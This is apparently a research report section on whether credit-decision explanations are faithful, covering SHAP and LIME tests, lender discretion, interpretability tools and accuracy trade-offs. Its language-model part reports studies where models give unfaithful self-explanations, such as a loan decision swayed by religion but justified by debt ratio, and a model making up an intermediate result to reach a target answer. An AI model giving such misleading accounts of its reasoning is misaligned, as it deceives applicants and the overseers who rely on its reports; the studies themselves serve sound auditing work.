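Some supervisors would accept safeguards in place of an explanation because they think the explanation is infeasible. That can mean four different things:

- The lender cannot compute an explanation with the time and computers it has.
- It can compute one, but the explanation is not faithful to the model.
- It can compute several explanations that are equally faithful but different, and nothing in the model singles one out.
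- It has a faithful explanation but cannot reduce it to a few reasons that a person can use.

The remedy depends on what is wrong with the explanation. A faster computer helps if it takes too long to calculate, and a better tool helps if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. When there are several faithful explanations, someone has to choose one and stick to that choice. But if a refusal depends on fifty factors at once, only a simpler model will allow an explanation that is both short and complete.

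Lenders can compute explanations for the boosted trees and neural networks that score applicants from tables of data, and the better tools seem reasonably faithful to the model. However, the same decision can have more than one explanation, and a short list of inputs seldom covers everything behind a refusal.

Computation is the smallest of these problems. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the inputs fell into six groups, so an exact Shapley calculation required 64 scores for each reference applicant and 3,200 for all 50. A computer can do that almost instantly. With several hundred separate inputs, nobody could finish the exact calculation, so lenders with large models group the inputs, take shortcuts or use estimates.

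### A test of commercial tools

Faithfulness is harder to establish because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a real model's refusals. Blattner and Spiess (2023) therefore used two indirect tests in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. The study, conducted at Stanford with FinRegLab, used American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017.

The researchers trained several models, including a logistic regression (the usual formula behind a scorecard), a boosted-tree model and a large neural network. The last two used hundreds of inputs. The researchers sampled 3,000 credit card applicants whose risk of default the boosted-tree model put above 10%, and treated them as refused. Five companies and four open-source programs each named four inputs as the reasons for each refusal.

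In the neighbour test, the researchers looked for another applicant whose values on the four named inputs were as close as possible to the refused applicant's. If those inputs account for the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too. In the change test, they altered the four inputs, mostly in the applicant's favour, and recorded how far the predicted chance of default fell. They also ran both tests on four inputs picked at random. These are the average results for the complex models:

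| How the four inputs were chosen | Neighbours the model would approve | Change in predicted default (percentage points) | Applicants who reach approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that hurt the applicant most (4 tools) | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The LIME tools did little better than chance except on the logistic regression. There they did much better, with 18% of neighbours approved, compared with 27% for random inputs. This is unsurprising because a logistic regression is already close to the straight-line formula that LIME fits.

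Two further tools used SHAP but ranked the inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. With these, the model would have approved between 15% and 24% of the neighbours. They calculated the effects in much the same way as the better tools, but their sorting meant the list of reasons could include facts that had helped the applicant. If a long credit history raised her score by 60 points and a missed payment lowered it by 40, such a tool would list the credit history first.

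The neighbour test is fairly easy to pass. Suppose a model uses total debt and ignores the number of cards, but a tool names the number of cards as a reason for refusal. People with equally many cards often have similar debts, so the model would refuse many of the neighbours anyway. The change test is stricter, because altering an input that the model ignores doesn't change the score. Blattner and Spiess also altered the inputs most closely correlated with the ones each tool had named. The inputs named by the four better SHAP tools did better than these substitutes on every complex model, which is good evidence that the tools identify inputs the model uses.

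The study doesn't prove that the tools pick out the most important inputs. It also didn't cover the wording that reaches the customer, partly because the credit bureau had required the researchers to hide some of the inputs' names from the companies. The models were also much less refined than a bank's own would be. Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that no after-the-fact method can be faithful to a complex credit model, and against assuming that a tool is faithful because a vendor sells it to explain credit decisions.

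A more technical worry about faithfulness is that a model may behave oddly on the composite records that Shapley methods use, because it was not trained on such combinations. Sudjianto and Burakov could measure this in their simulation because they knew the true risk of every composite. The model's typical error was between 0.24 and 0.27 in log odds, about the same as for the refused applicants themselves (0.23 to 0.30). However, they switched related inputs together, and a lender that switches every input separately might see larger errors.

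### How much four reasons can cover

Even the best tool in the change test moved only 15% of the refused applicants to approval. Blattner and Spiess point out that each input has a small effect in a model with hundreds of inputs, that they kept every change within the range found in the data, and that many of the 3,000 applicants started far from approval.

They also asked companies for a plan that would get each refused applicant approved within a year, ideally with no more than four changes:

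| Model | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants approved after them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

These averages don't show the steep trade-off between getting more applicants approved and proposing fewer changes. For the boosted trees, the most successful tool got 98% of applicants approved but proposed 235 changes for each of them, while the least successful proposed only four and got 7% approved. Many of the proposed changes were also larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

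The figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. When somebody pays off a credit card, her balance, utilisation, average utilisation over the year and several other inputs all improve together, so one action counts as a dozen changes. The researchers had not told the companies which inputs tend to move together, so the tools could not use this information. Some companies also supplied models of their own, and for three of these about 30% of applicants could reach approval with three or four changes, most of them within the normal range.

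The plans for approval differed considerably from the reasons for refusal. For the boosted trees and the large neural network, the median applicant's plan shared only one input with her four reasons, and more than a third of applicants had plans that shared none. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since the main reason for a refusal may be a bankruptcy, which the applicant cannot change. A lender that wants to give both reasons and advice should therefore work them out separately and label each.

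A legal notice has to name only the principal reasons for a decision, so it can contain less than a plan or a complete account. As *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* notes, it is also part of a wider framework that lets people challenge decisions based on inaccurate data. A partial list can still help an applicant do that if it includes the false entry, but not if that entry is one of forty small factors the lender left out.

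Grouping related inputs into broader reasons should also improve coverage. Blattner and Spiess did not test this directly, but they think it could help considerably.

### Unstable explanations

If two applicants have almost the same record and almost the same score, one would expect them to get much the same reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, found that this often fails. For each record they searched nearby records for the one that changed the explanation most, relative to the change in the record itself:

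L = largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the original record, x′ is a record close to it, E is the list of numbers the method assigns to the inputs, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists. A large L means a slight change in the record can produce a very different explanation.

LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a simple linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In a test of another method on images, the explanation changed markedly even though the model's confidence moved only from 73.08% to 73.07%. None of the reported results were specific to lending, and both the tools and the usual ways of running them have changed since 2018.

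A sudden change in an explanation isn't always a fault. Take the altered scorecard, in which a missed payment costs 80 points instead of 40 once utilisation passes 30%, and keep the original reference applicant. Two applicants each earn 34 thousand and have missed one payment:

| | 30% utilisation | 31% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 568 | 526.5 |
| Points lost to income | 12 | 12 |
| Points lost to utilisation | 15 | 36.5 |
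| Points lost to the missed payment | 40 | 60 |

A change of one percentage point in utilisation more than doubles its share. The explanation is still faithful because the model itself jumps at that point, and a steadier explanation would hide the jump. An applicant might reasonably object to the model, but not to the explanation.

An explanation is more worrying when it changes while the score and the model's behaviour for similar applicants stay the same. A lender can test for this by making trivial changes to a refused applicant's record, such as adding ten dollars of income, and counting how often the main reason changes. If it changes often and the score barely changes, the lender has grounds to distrust the tool, or at least the order in which it lists the reasons.

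### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods for explaining the same predictions. One data set covered 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 inputs each. For every pair of methods, the researchers measured how many of the leading inputs the two shared and whether the order and direction matched. The methods disagreed more on the German loans than on data about criminal defendants, which had only seven inputs. They disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression.

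The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often met such disagreements at work. One described two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the denial or against it. In a second study, the researchers showed people conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people said they picked one by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

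Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The first scorecard in this report has no interactions at all, yet it gives two rankings:

| | Effect of one more unit | Points lost against the reference applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 per payment | 40 |
| Income | 2 per thousand | 12 |
| Utilisation | 1.5 per percentage point | 45 |

A method that reports the effect of one more unit ranks utilisation last, and a method that divides the gap ranks it first. Both describe the formula correctly. Krishna and colleagues found this kind of split in their data. Two methods that report slopes agreed consistently with each other, as did two that multiply a slope by an input or by a change in that input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. Regulators who ask for "the model's reasons" therefore need to be more specific about what they want, and they shouldn't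 treat such a conflict as evidence that one of the methods is broken.

It is more concerning when two explanations disagree about whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant, as with the bankruptcy. Both can be right if they use different reference applicants, but if they used the same comparison, at least one is probably wrong.

The commercial tools disagreed too. Two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four inputs on the complex models, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. Blattner and Spiess say that most of the disagreement between good tools disappears when related inputs are grouped, but their own figures are less encouraging. Sorting the inputs into 14 types of information, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, raised the overlap to 2.3 out of four. Sorting them by loan product raised it to 3.1, but this left only four categories, so a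 good deal of agreement would arise by chance. However, the inputs that the better tools selected were more closely correlated than random pairs, so some of the remaining differences are between inputs that carry nearly the same information.

Changing the model affects the reasons more than changing the tool does. With the better SHAP tools, the boosted trees and the large neural network shared only 30% of their reasons for the same applicants, or about 1.2 out of four. The two models may really use different inputs, so the low overlap doesn't imply a defect in the tools. It does mean that an applicant's reasons depend partly on which model the lender chose.

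*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares SHAP rankings across different models using data on Taiwanese credit card customers. The strongest and weakest variables kept fairly stable ranks, while those in the middle shifted considerably. The study recommends that lenders scrutinize the unstable variables further before using them in explanations to customers. If the pattern also holds for individual refusals, the first reason in a notice will usually be more reliable than the fourth.

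When explanation methods disagree, one response is to train the model so that they agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can set in advance. This could be useful if the training makes the model simpler. But agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can make the same mistake.

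### Conflicting tests of faithfulness

Measuring which explanation is most faithful may not settle these disagreements, because the many measures researchers have proposed can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues take three well-known measures and prove that any two of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Their example of a refused applicant with interacting factors can illustrate the problem. Delinquency adds 3 units of risk, recent inquiries add 2.5, and a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 but only in combination, so she is 9.5 units above the reference applicant. Suppose the lender refuses anyone more than 3.5 units above it, and consider two possible notices:

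| | Delinquency and inquiries | Delinquency and utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk left if both named factors matched the reference applicant's | 4.0, refused | 2.5, approved |
| Risk if only the named factors were bad | 5.5, refused | 3.0, approved |

Comprehensiveness measures how much the risk falls when the tester removes the factors an explanation names. The notice that names utilisation scores higher on this measure, because removing utilisation and delinquency lowers the risk by 7 units, while removing delinquency and inquiries lowers it by only 5.5. Sufficiency measures how high the risk stays with the named factors alone. The notice that names inquiries scores higher on sufficiency, and a Shapley ranking also places it first.

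Both notices describe the model accurately. The first lists delinquency and inquiries, which would have been enough to refuse the applicant even if the rest of her record had been good. The second lists delinquency and utilisation, which were not enough on their own, but she would have been approved without them. An applicant who wants to know whether the refusal had solid grounds may prefer the first notice. The second is more useful if she is looking for an error that led to the refusal.

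Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a sound but incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a lender can list factors without specifying what it is claiming about them. Once the lender specifies the claim, anyone with access to the model can check whether it is true. The proof does not show how often the measures conflict on real notices, and the researchers did not count these cases. Such conflicts may be rare in a model with few interactions.

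### When the lender chooses the explanation

Developers looking for faults in their own model can compare several explanations and learn from all of them, but an applicant gets only one, which the lender chooses. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes after-the-fact explanations unsuitable for disputes between applicants and lenders.

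An applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so the lender has an incentive to give her one that she cannot contest. When the model is complicated, a refusal has no single true explanation against which an examiner could check the lender's version. The lender can therefore choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and defend each choice as reasonable. Lenders can also make explanations look innocuous when the model is not.

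In the German loan data, the researchers found that a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, each a true statement about what would have changed the result. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. On medical data, the researchers found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of an accurate model from those of a model trained on random labels. An examiner therefore learns very little by just reading explanations and finding them sensible.

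Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can run the model does not need the lender's explanations, because she can test directly whether, for example, it treats men and women differently. They conclude that if a society will not give lenders any discretion over their explanations, it has to forbid black boxes for such decisions.

The strongest claim here is that discretion favours whoever holds it. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, 32% of main reasons changed with the reference group. If the same share held for real applicants, a lender that refuses 20,000 people a year and is allowed to choose the reference group afterwards for each case could pick the more convenient main reason for about 6,400 of them.

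If a lender publishes its explanation method, its reference group, how it groups inputs and how many reasons it gives, it loses most of its freedom to choose whatever suits it in a particular dispute. An examiner can then run the published method on the applicant's record and check whether it produces the same reasons. Bordt and colleagues are right that this would test only whether the notice is consistent with the method, not whether the method is uniquely correct. But consistency with a sensible public method may be enough for a notice that has to state principal reasons.

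A lender would still have some discretion. It could try several explanation methods before publishing one and choose whichever produces the blandest notices overall. It could also choose between equally accurate models based partly on which reasons would appear in the notices. A supervisor can reduce the first problem by prescribing a method or by asking the lender to report how the reasons would have differed under the main alternatives. The second is harder to prevent, although the reasons would at least be faithful to the model the lender used. American rules do not impose a single method, so a lender would have to commit to one voluntarily or under pressure from a supervisor.

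The lender's and borrower's interests are also less opposed than the argument assumes. A lender that refuses a good borrower because of a namesake's missed payment loses the interest she would have paid, so both sides usually want the truth about factual errors. Their interests conflict when the true reason would embarrass the lender or expose it to a lawsuit. In those cases, as Bordt and colleagues say, an examiner's direct tests are the better protection.

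However, those tests cannot replace the notice, because an examiner who runs the model on the merged credit file will find that it works as the lender intended.

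## Can language models explain their own decisions?

A notice is harder to write when a language model has assessed the application. If the lender gives the model the whole loan file as text, there is no fixed list of inputs to divide the result among, and nobody knows what a reference applicant's covering letter should contain.

Details that are irrelevant to a decision can change a language model's output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a comma from the input can be enough. It also notes that models may still label texts as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. The label must then come from something else, such as patterns in the training data. A bank whose vendor does not disclose that data cannot tell what patterns the model applies to a loan file.

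Variation between runs makes it harder to confirm a reason by correcting one fact and running the model again. Suppose a language model refuses an applicant in 80% of runs when her credit utilisation is wrong, and in 60% once the lender corrects it. With five runs of each version, chance typically moves the difference by 28 percentage points, which is more than the 20-point difference itself. With 100 runs of each, chance moves it by only about 6 points, so the lender can tell that the wrong figure made a refusal more likely. The lender still can't say that the wrong figure caused this refusal, since the model refuses her in most runs even with the correct figure.

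A firm can switch off the random draws, which makes the answers repeatable but no less sensitive to a comma.

The lender can ask the model to explain its decision, but if the lender asks only after the applicant complains, the explanation comes from a new run, and the vendor may have updated the model since. Asking for an explanation at the time of the decision can make the model's answers less accurate, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note.

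A firm can use a language model to decide a case and explain its decision, to put the figures behind another model's score into prose, or to explain a decision made by fixed rules. American guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI, but a lender must give the applicant accurate reasons whichever way it uses the model.

### When the model decides and explains itself

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. An explanation requires evidence that the account reflects what actually produced the decision. Wang discusses language models' accounts of human choices, but the distinction also applies to a model's account of its own output. Suppose a model refuses a loan and gives high card balances as the reason. A loan officer might have predicted the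 refusal, and the balances might be a sensible ground for it, but the applicant's poor English could still have been the deciding factor.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations carry real information. They gave 18 models, including leading ones of the time, questions with two possible answers, such as whether an employee would soon leave or a patient had heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Another model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would answer about a similar case that differed in one or two facts. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets, and five different predictors. They measured the benefit like this:

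G = (a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the share of correct guesses without the explanation, and a is the share with it. If explanations raise the share from 75% to 83%, they remove 8 of the 25 percentage points of error, so G is 32%.

The explanations helped for all 18 models, with G between 11% and 37%. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong guesses.

Any sensible rationale would provide much of this benefit. The researchers replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the kind of weaker alternative that Wang wants tests to rule out. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, G was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the process that generates its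 output. That seems slightly too strong, since the models' own explanations contained something an outsider could not supply, though roughly nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on it.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. For leading models, the figure was about 7%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

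Variation between runs accounts for only part of the failures. For one open model, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a G of 78%, while the model's explanations reached 36%. G also varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. None of the data sets concerned loan approvals.

Other researchers plant an influence in the question and check whether the model acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues, among others, did this in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. *Lie to Me* also describes tests in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though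 those tests covered only one type of hint. Mayne and colleagues add that planted hints sway newer models less often, which makes such tests less informative.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about lending. The researchers had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model suggested facts that might sway the decision and wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that fact. The researchers counted the applications whose two versions received different decisions. If the fact has no influence, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. With 100 changed decisions, chance would give about 50 each way, give or take 5, so a split of 70 to 30 would show a real influence.

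They called an influence unmentioned if the model cited the fact as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed:

| Unmentioned influence | Models affected | Effect on approvals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicants favoured | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient English favoured | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone favoured | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minorities favoured | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
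| Minority religions favoured | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

In one pair of applications given to Claude Sonnet 4, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one application and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, and its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across all the applications where this sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion. A lender that copied the explanation for the rejection into a notice would give a reason that applied equally to the approved application.

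The rewritten applications may have differed in ways the researchers did not intend, so the existence of each effect is more certain than its direction. The models are also older than today's best, but training in reasoning may not fix the problem. The researchers found the same number of unmentioned influences in a reasoning model as in a related non-reasoning model.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned personal characteristics far more often than the other models did, sometimes to call them irrelevant to underwriting. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a remark as mentioning the characteristic. A lender should apply a stricter test, since a model can call a characteristic irrelevant and still give a different answer when that characteristic changes.

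These results are compatible with the benefit that Mayne and colleagues found. An influence of 3.7 percentage points changes few decisions, so an explanation that omits it can still help predict most of what the model does. But the law may forbid the omitted influence. A lender should therefore test the model's explanation of its own decision. It can change the facts that the explanation names and run the case many times, which might support the reasons in one applicant's notice. It can also look for unnamed influences across thousands of applications, although this can only show how the model treats applicants in general.

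### When the model puts figures into prose

A lender can instead leave the decision to a scoring model, calculate each factor's contribution with a tool such as SHAP, and have a language model write the explanation. The explanation is then easier to check, because the lender can compare it with the calculated contributions.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built such a system from a public data set of 32,581 loan applications. They averaged each factor's SHAP and LIME values and passed the top four factors to a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. They instructed the model to write two or three sentences that named at least three factors and described how they changed the risk, and they turned off its random sampling.

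They then audited the text for one applicant, a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a venture. The scoring model estimated a 94% chance of default.

| Factor | According to the figures | According to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised risk (0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised risk | Raised risk |
| Venture purpose | Lowered risk (0.072) | Raised risk |
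| Income | Lowered risk (0.057) | Raised risk |
| Age | Lowered risk (0.009) | Raised risk |

The text was fluent and gave the right overall level of risk, but it reversed the direction of three factors. It also left out the loan amount, which had by far the largest effect, and named age, which was not among the four factors supplied. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model's general associations, such as the idea that ventures are risky, overrode the figures.

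This is a single case from a very small model, and the researchers give no failure rate. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the system had no way to catch this one, and with random sampling turned off, it would produce the same false text every time.

Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks. Every factor in the text must be among those supplied, its direction must match the figures, and the text must mention the largest factor. If a text fails, the lender sends a standard template instead. These checks take little effort, so a lender that uses a language model for this purpose has little reason to omit them.

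Text that passes the checks is faithful to the figures, but the figures may be poor. In this system, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them differently, so averaging them produced a ranking that neither method supported. A previous default also had almost no weight in the figures, because the loan grade already reflected it. A notice that named the grade but not the default would describe the scoring model accurately, but if the default was somebody else's, the applicant would not know to dispute it.

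An American notice only has to name the factors, so a template can produce it without a language model. A language model may be more useful for answering a customer's questions afterwards, but those answers are harder to check automatically.

### When fixed rules have made the decision

When a lender decides by fixed rules, it knows exactly why it refused someone, and the language model only has to state the reason. The explanation can still be misleading, even if everything in it is true.

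Suppose a mortgage lender refuses anyone whose payments on other debts exceed 20% of income. It also refuses anyone who wants to borrow more than 80% of the home's value. An applicant fails both rules:

| What she changes | Payments on other debts | Loan as a share of the home's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% (fails) | 85% (fails) | Refused |
| Pays off her car loan | 18% (passes) | 85% (fails) | Refused |
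| Saves a larger deposit | 26% (fails) | 78% (passes) | Refused |
| Both | 18% (passes) | 78% (passes) | Approved |

The refusal is overdetermined: either failure alone would have been enough to cause it. A letter that names only her debts would be true, but acting on it could leave her further from a mortgage. She may spend her savings on the car loan, apply again and learn that her deposit is too small.

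*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) sets out when an explanation gives a person a way to reverse a refusal. The explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the refusal. If the reasons have no facts in common, it must cite a separate fact for each, but a fact they all share can be enough on its own. For example, if both of a lender's rules depended on income, a large enough raise could satisfy both.

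Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules. Some of the rules controlled access to computer systems, and others determined who qualified for American food assistance, public housing or student aid. The models wrote 141,750 explanations for refusals. A language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal.

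In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either was enough to disqualify them, but the model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. In six of the seven sets of rules, at least 95% of the refusals with several independent reasons would likewise have stood if any one reason were removed.

The five leading commercial models cited enough facts 92% to 99% of the time on refusals that could have more than one reason. The smallest models, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, did so 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, even the commercial models averaged only 84%.

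Checking whether the reasons were true did not reliably show whether acting on an explanation would work. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused even after acting on them. Arunkumar V also had the model GPT-6 Luna rate the explanations. Its ratings of whether the reasons were correct ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its ratings of whether acting on the explanation would work did so 97% of the time.

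Telling the weaker open models to list every rule behind the refusal raised each model's success rate by 14 to 61 percentage points. Telling three of the small models to say exactly what the person should change made almost no difference. A person who fully followed their advice would have been approved only 17% to 21% of the time. When the prompt included a complete list of the reasons, the same three models cited enough facts in an average of 95% of their explanations.

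The study did not cover credit, and it counted every possible combination of facts equally, so its rates are not those of real applicants. But a lender with several strict cut-offs faces the same problem. An applicant who fails five independent rules could receive a lawful notice with four reasons, the most that the CFPB considers helpful, fix all four problems and be refused again. The lender could at least state that further reasons apply. Since it knows the rules, it can also use an ordinary program to list every failure, and a language model only to improve the wording.

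### Tracing the computation inside the model

Researchers can also examine a language model's internal computation instead of relying on the model's explanation of its decision. One way is to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led from an input to a particular piece of output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces individual outputs. The units of a neural network are hard to interpret because they usually take part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million units called features, many of which corresponded to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each input, they traced how the active features affected one another and the output, discarded those with little effect, and grouped related ones by hand. The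 resulting graph described the substitute, so they checked it by suppressing groups of features in the original model and observing what changed.

In one test, the input described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen. The model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. The input did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the graph showed that features for it had led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a sign of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented internally.

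This is closer to what Wang means by an explanation, because the experiment changed a supposed cause and the output changed with it. The method can also show that a model's stated working is false. In another case, the researchers found that the model had started from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

A graph might similarly reveal that features for religion had contributed to a loan refusal. If it showed no such features, that would be only weak evidence that religion had played no part. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and they warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety. Their published diagrams are simplifications, and they conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

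The work has since become cheaper. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that produces these graphs for models whose weights are public. Annotating a graph by hand can still take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe and group the features, at a cost of 3 to 61 cents per graph. They tested this on 100 questions that required an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The automatic labels identified that step for 97 of the questions. Increasing the activity of the features for that step made the right answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

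However, the model they examined had only about 2 billion parameters, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to capture what researchers already knew about how it worked. That is a serious weakness for lending, where a decision may depend on comparing several amounts.

Two other projects take the automation further. *ADAG* (2026) describes software that traces a computation, groups its parts and writes a description of each group. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies tracing to individual sentences of a model's written reasoning to find where the text diverges from the internal computation.

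Turning an attribution graph into a customer notice would still take a lot of work. The lender needs access to the model's weights, which vendors of closed models do not normally provide. Each graph also explains only one piece of output. If the model writes a page of analysis before the word "refuse", the graph for that word may lead mostly back to the analysis, which the lender would have to trace as well. The lender would then have to reduce the result to a few reasons, making the same choices about grouping and comparison as with simpler models. For now, attribution graphs are more useful to researchers investigating a suspicious pattern than to a bank answering a refused applicant.

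A lender can avoid most of these difficulties if the language model only extracts facts and a scorecard makes the decision. Suppose the model reads an applicant's payslips and enters her income as 34 thousand when it is 43 thousand. The lender can still easily work out the scorecard's reasons, and if it shows her the income figure as well as naming income as a factor, she can spot the mistake immediately. However, the lender gives up any predictions the language model might have made from the rest of her file.

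## How much accuracy is lost by using only directly readable models?

A lender that uses a scorecard to make decisions gives up any extra accuracy a more complex model would have provided. Rudin would forbid black boxes only where a readable model performs equally well, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would waive explainability only for a model that clearly outperforms simpler ones. Both proposals therefore depend on how much more accurate the complex model is.

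### What one point of accuracy is worth

Researchers usually compare credit models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One point of AUC means 0.01. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 5%, 10% and 20% for three borrowers who repaid, and at 15% and 30% for two who defaulted. It correctly ranks five of the six pairs that match a borrower who defaulted with one who repaid, so its AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

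To turn points into loans, suppose that 100,000 people apply, 10% of them would default, and the lender approves the 80,000 with the lowest predicted risk. Assume also that the scores of people who would repay form a bell curve, and that the scores of people who would default form an equally wide one, shifted towards higher risk. Then:

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here d is the size of the shift in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

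| AUC | Defaults among 80,000 approved | Loans possible at a 6.3% default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5,046 | 80,000 |
| 0.76 | 4,893 | 81,700 |
| 0.77 | 4,738 | 83,200 |

One extra point prevents 153 defaults without reducing the number of loans. If each default costs the lender $5,000, this saves about $765,000, or a little under $10 per loan. Alternatively, the lender can keep its default rate the same and approve about 1,700 more people.

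Real gains can be smaller than this. Pratama and Tseng compared credit-scoring models, and their best, which combined five others, beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) by 1.4 AUC points. In the worked example, a gain of that size would prevent about 2% of all defaults, but in their test the combined model caught only six more defaults out of 1,422, or 0.4%, and wrongly refused four fewer good applicants. AUC averages over every possible cut-off, but a lender uses only one, and two models may differ mainly at the others. Pratama and Tseng conclude that a lender would gain more from choosing its cut-off carefully than from searching for a better model.

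### Recent comparisons on credit data

Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 performed best, with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the boosted-tree programs. TabPFN-3 is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. A lender supplies past loans and their outcomes along with the new applicant's record, and the network returns a probability without being fitted to those loans.

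That comparison is between two opaque models. Measuring the accuracy lost by using a readable model requires comparing complex models with logistic regression or newer readable models. Baesens and colleagues did this in a side experiment on six large data sets, removing defaults to see how the models performed as defaults became rarer. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) gives figures for Taiwanese credit cards. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) uses loans from Lending Club, an American platform on which individuals lent to each other.

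| Data | Readable model | Complex model | Advantage of the complex model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six large data sets, 15% default | Logistic regression, 0.716 | CatBoost, 0.770 | 5.4 |
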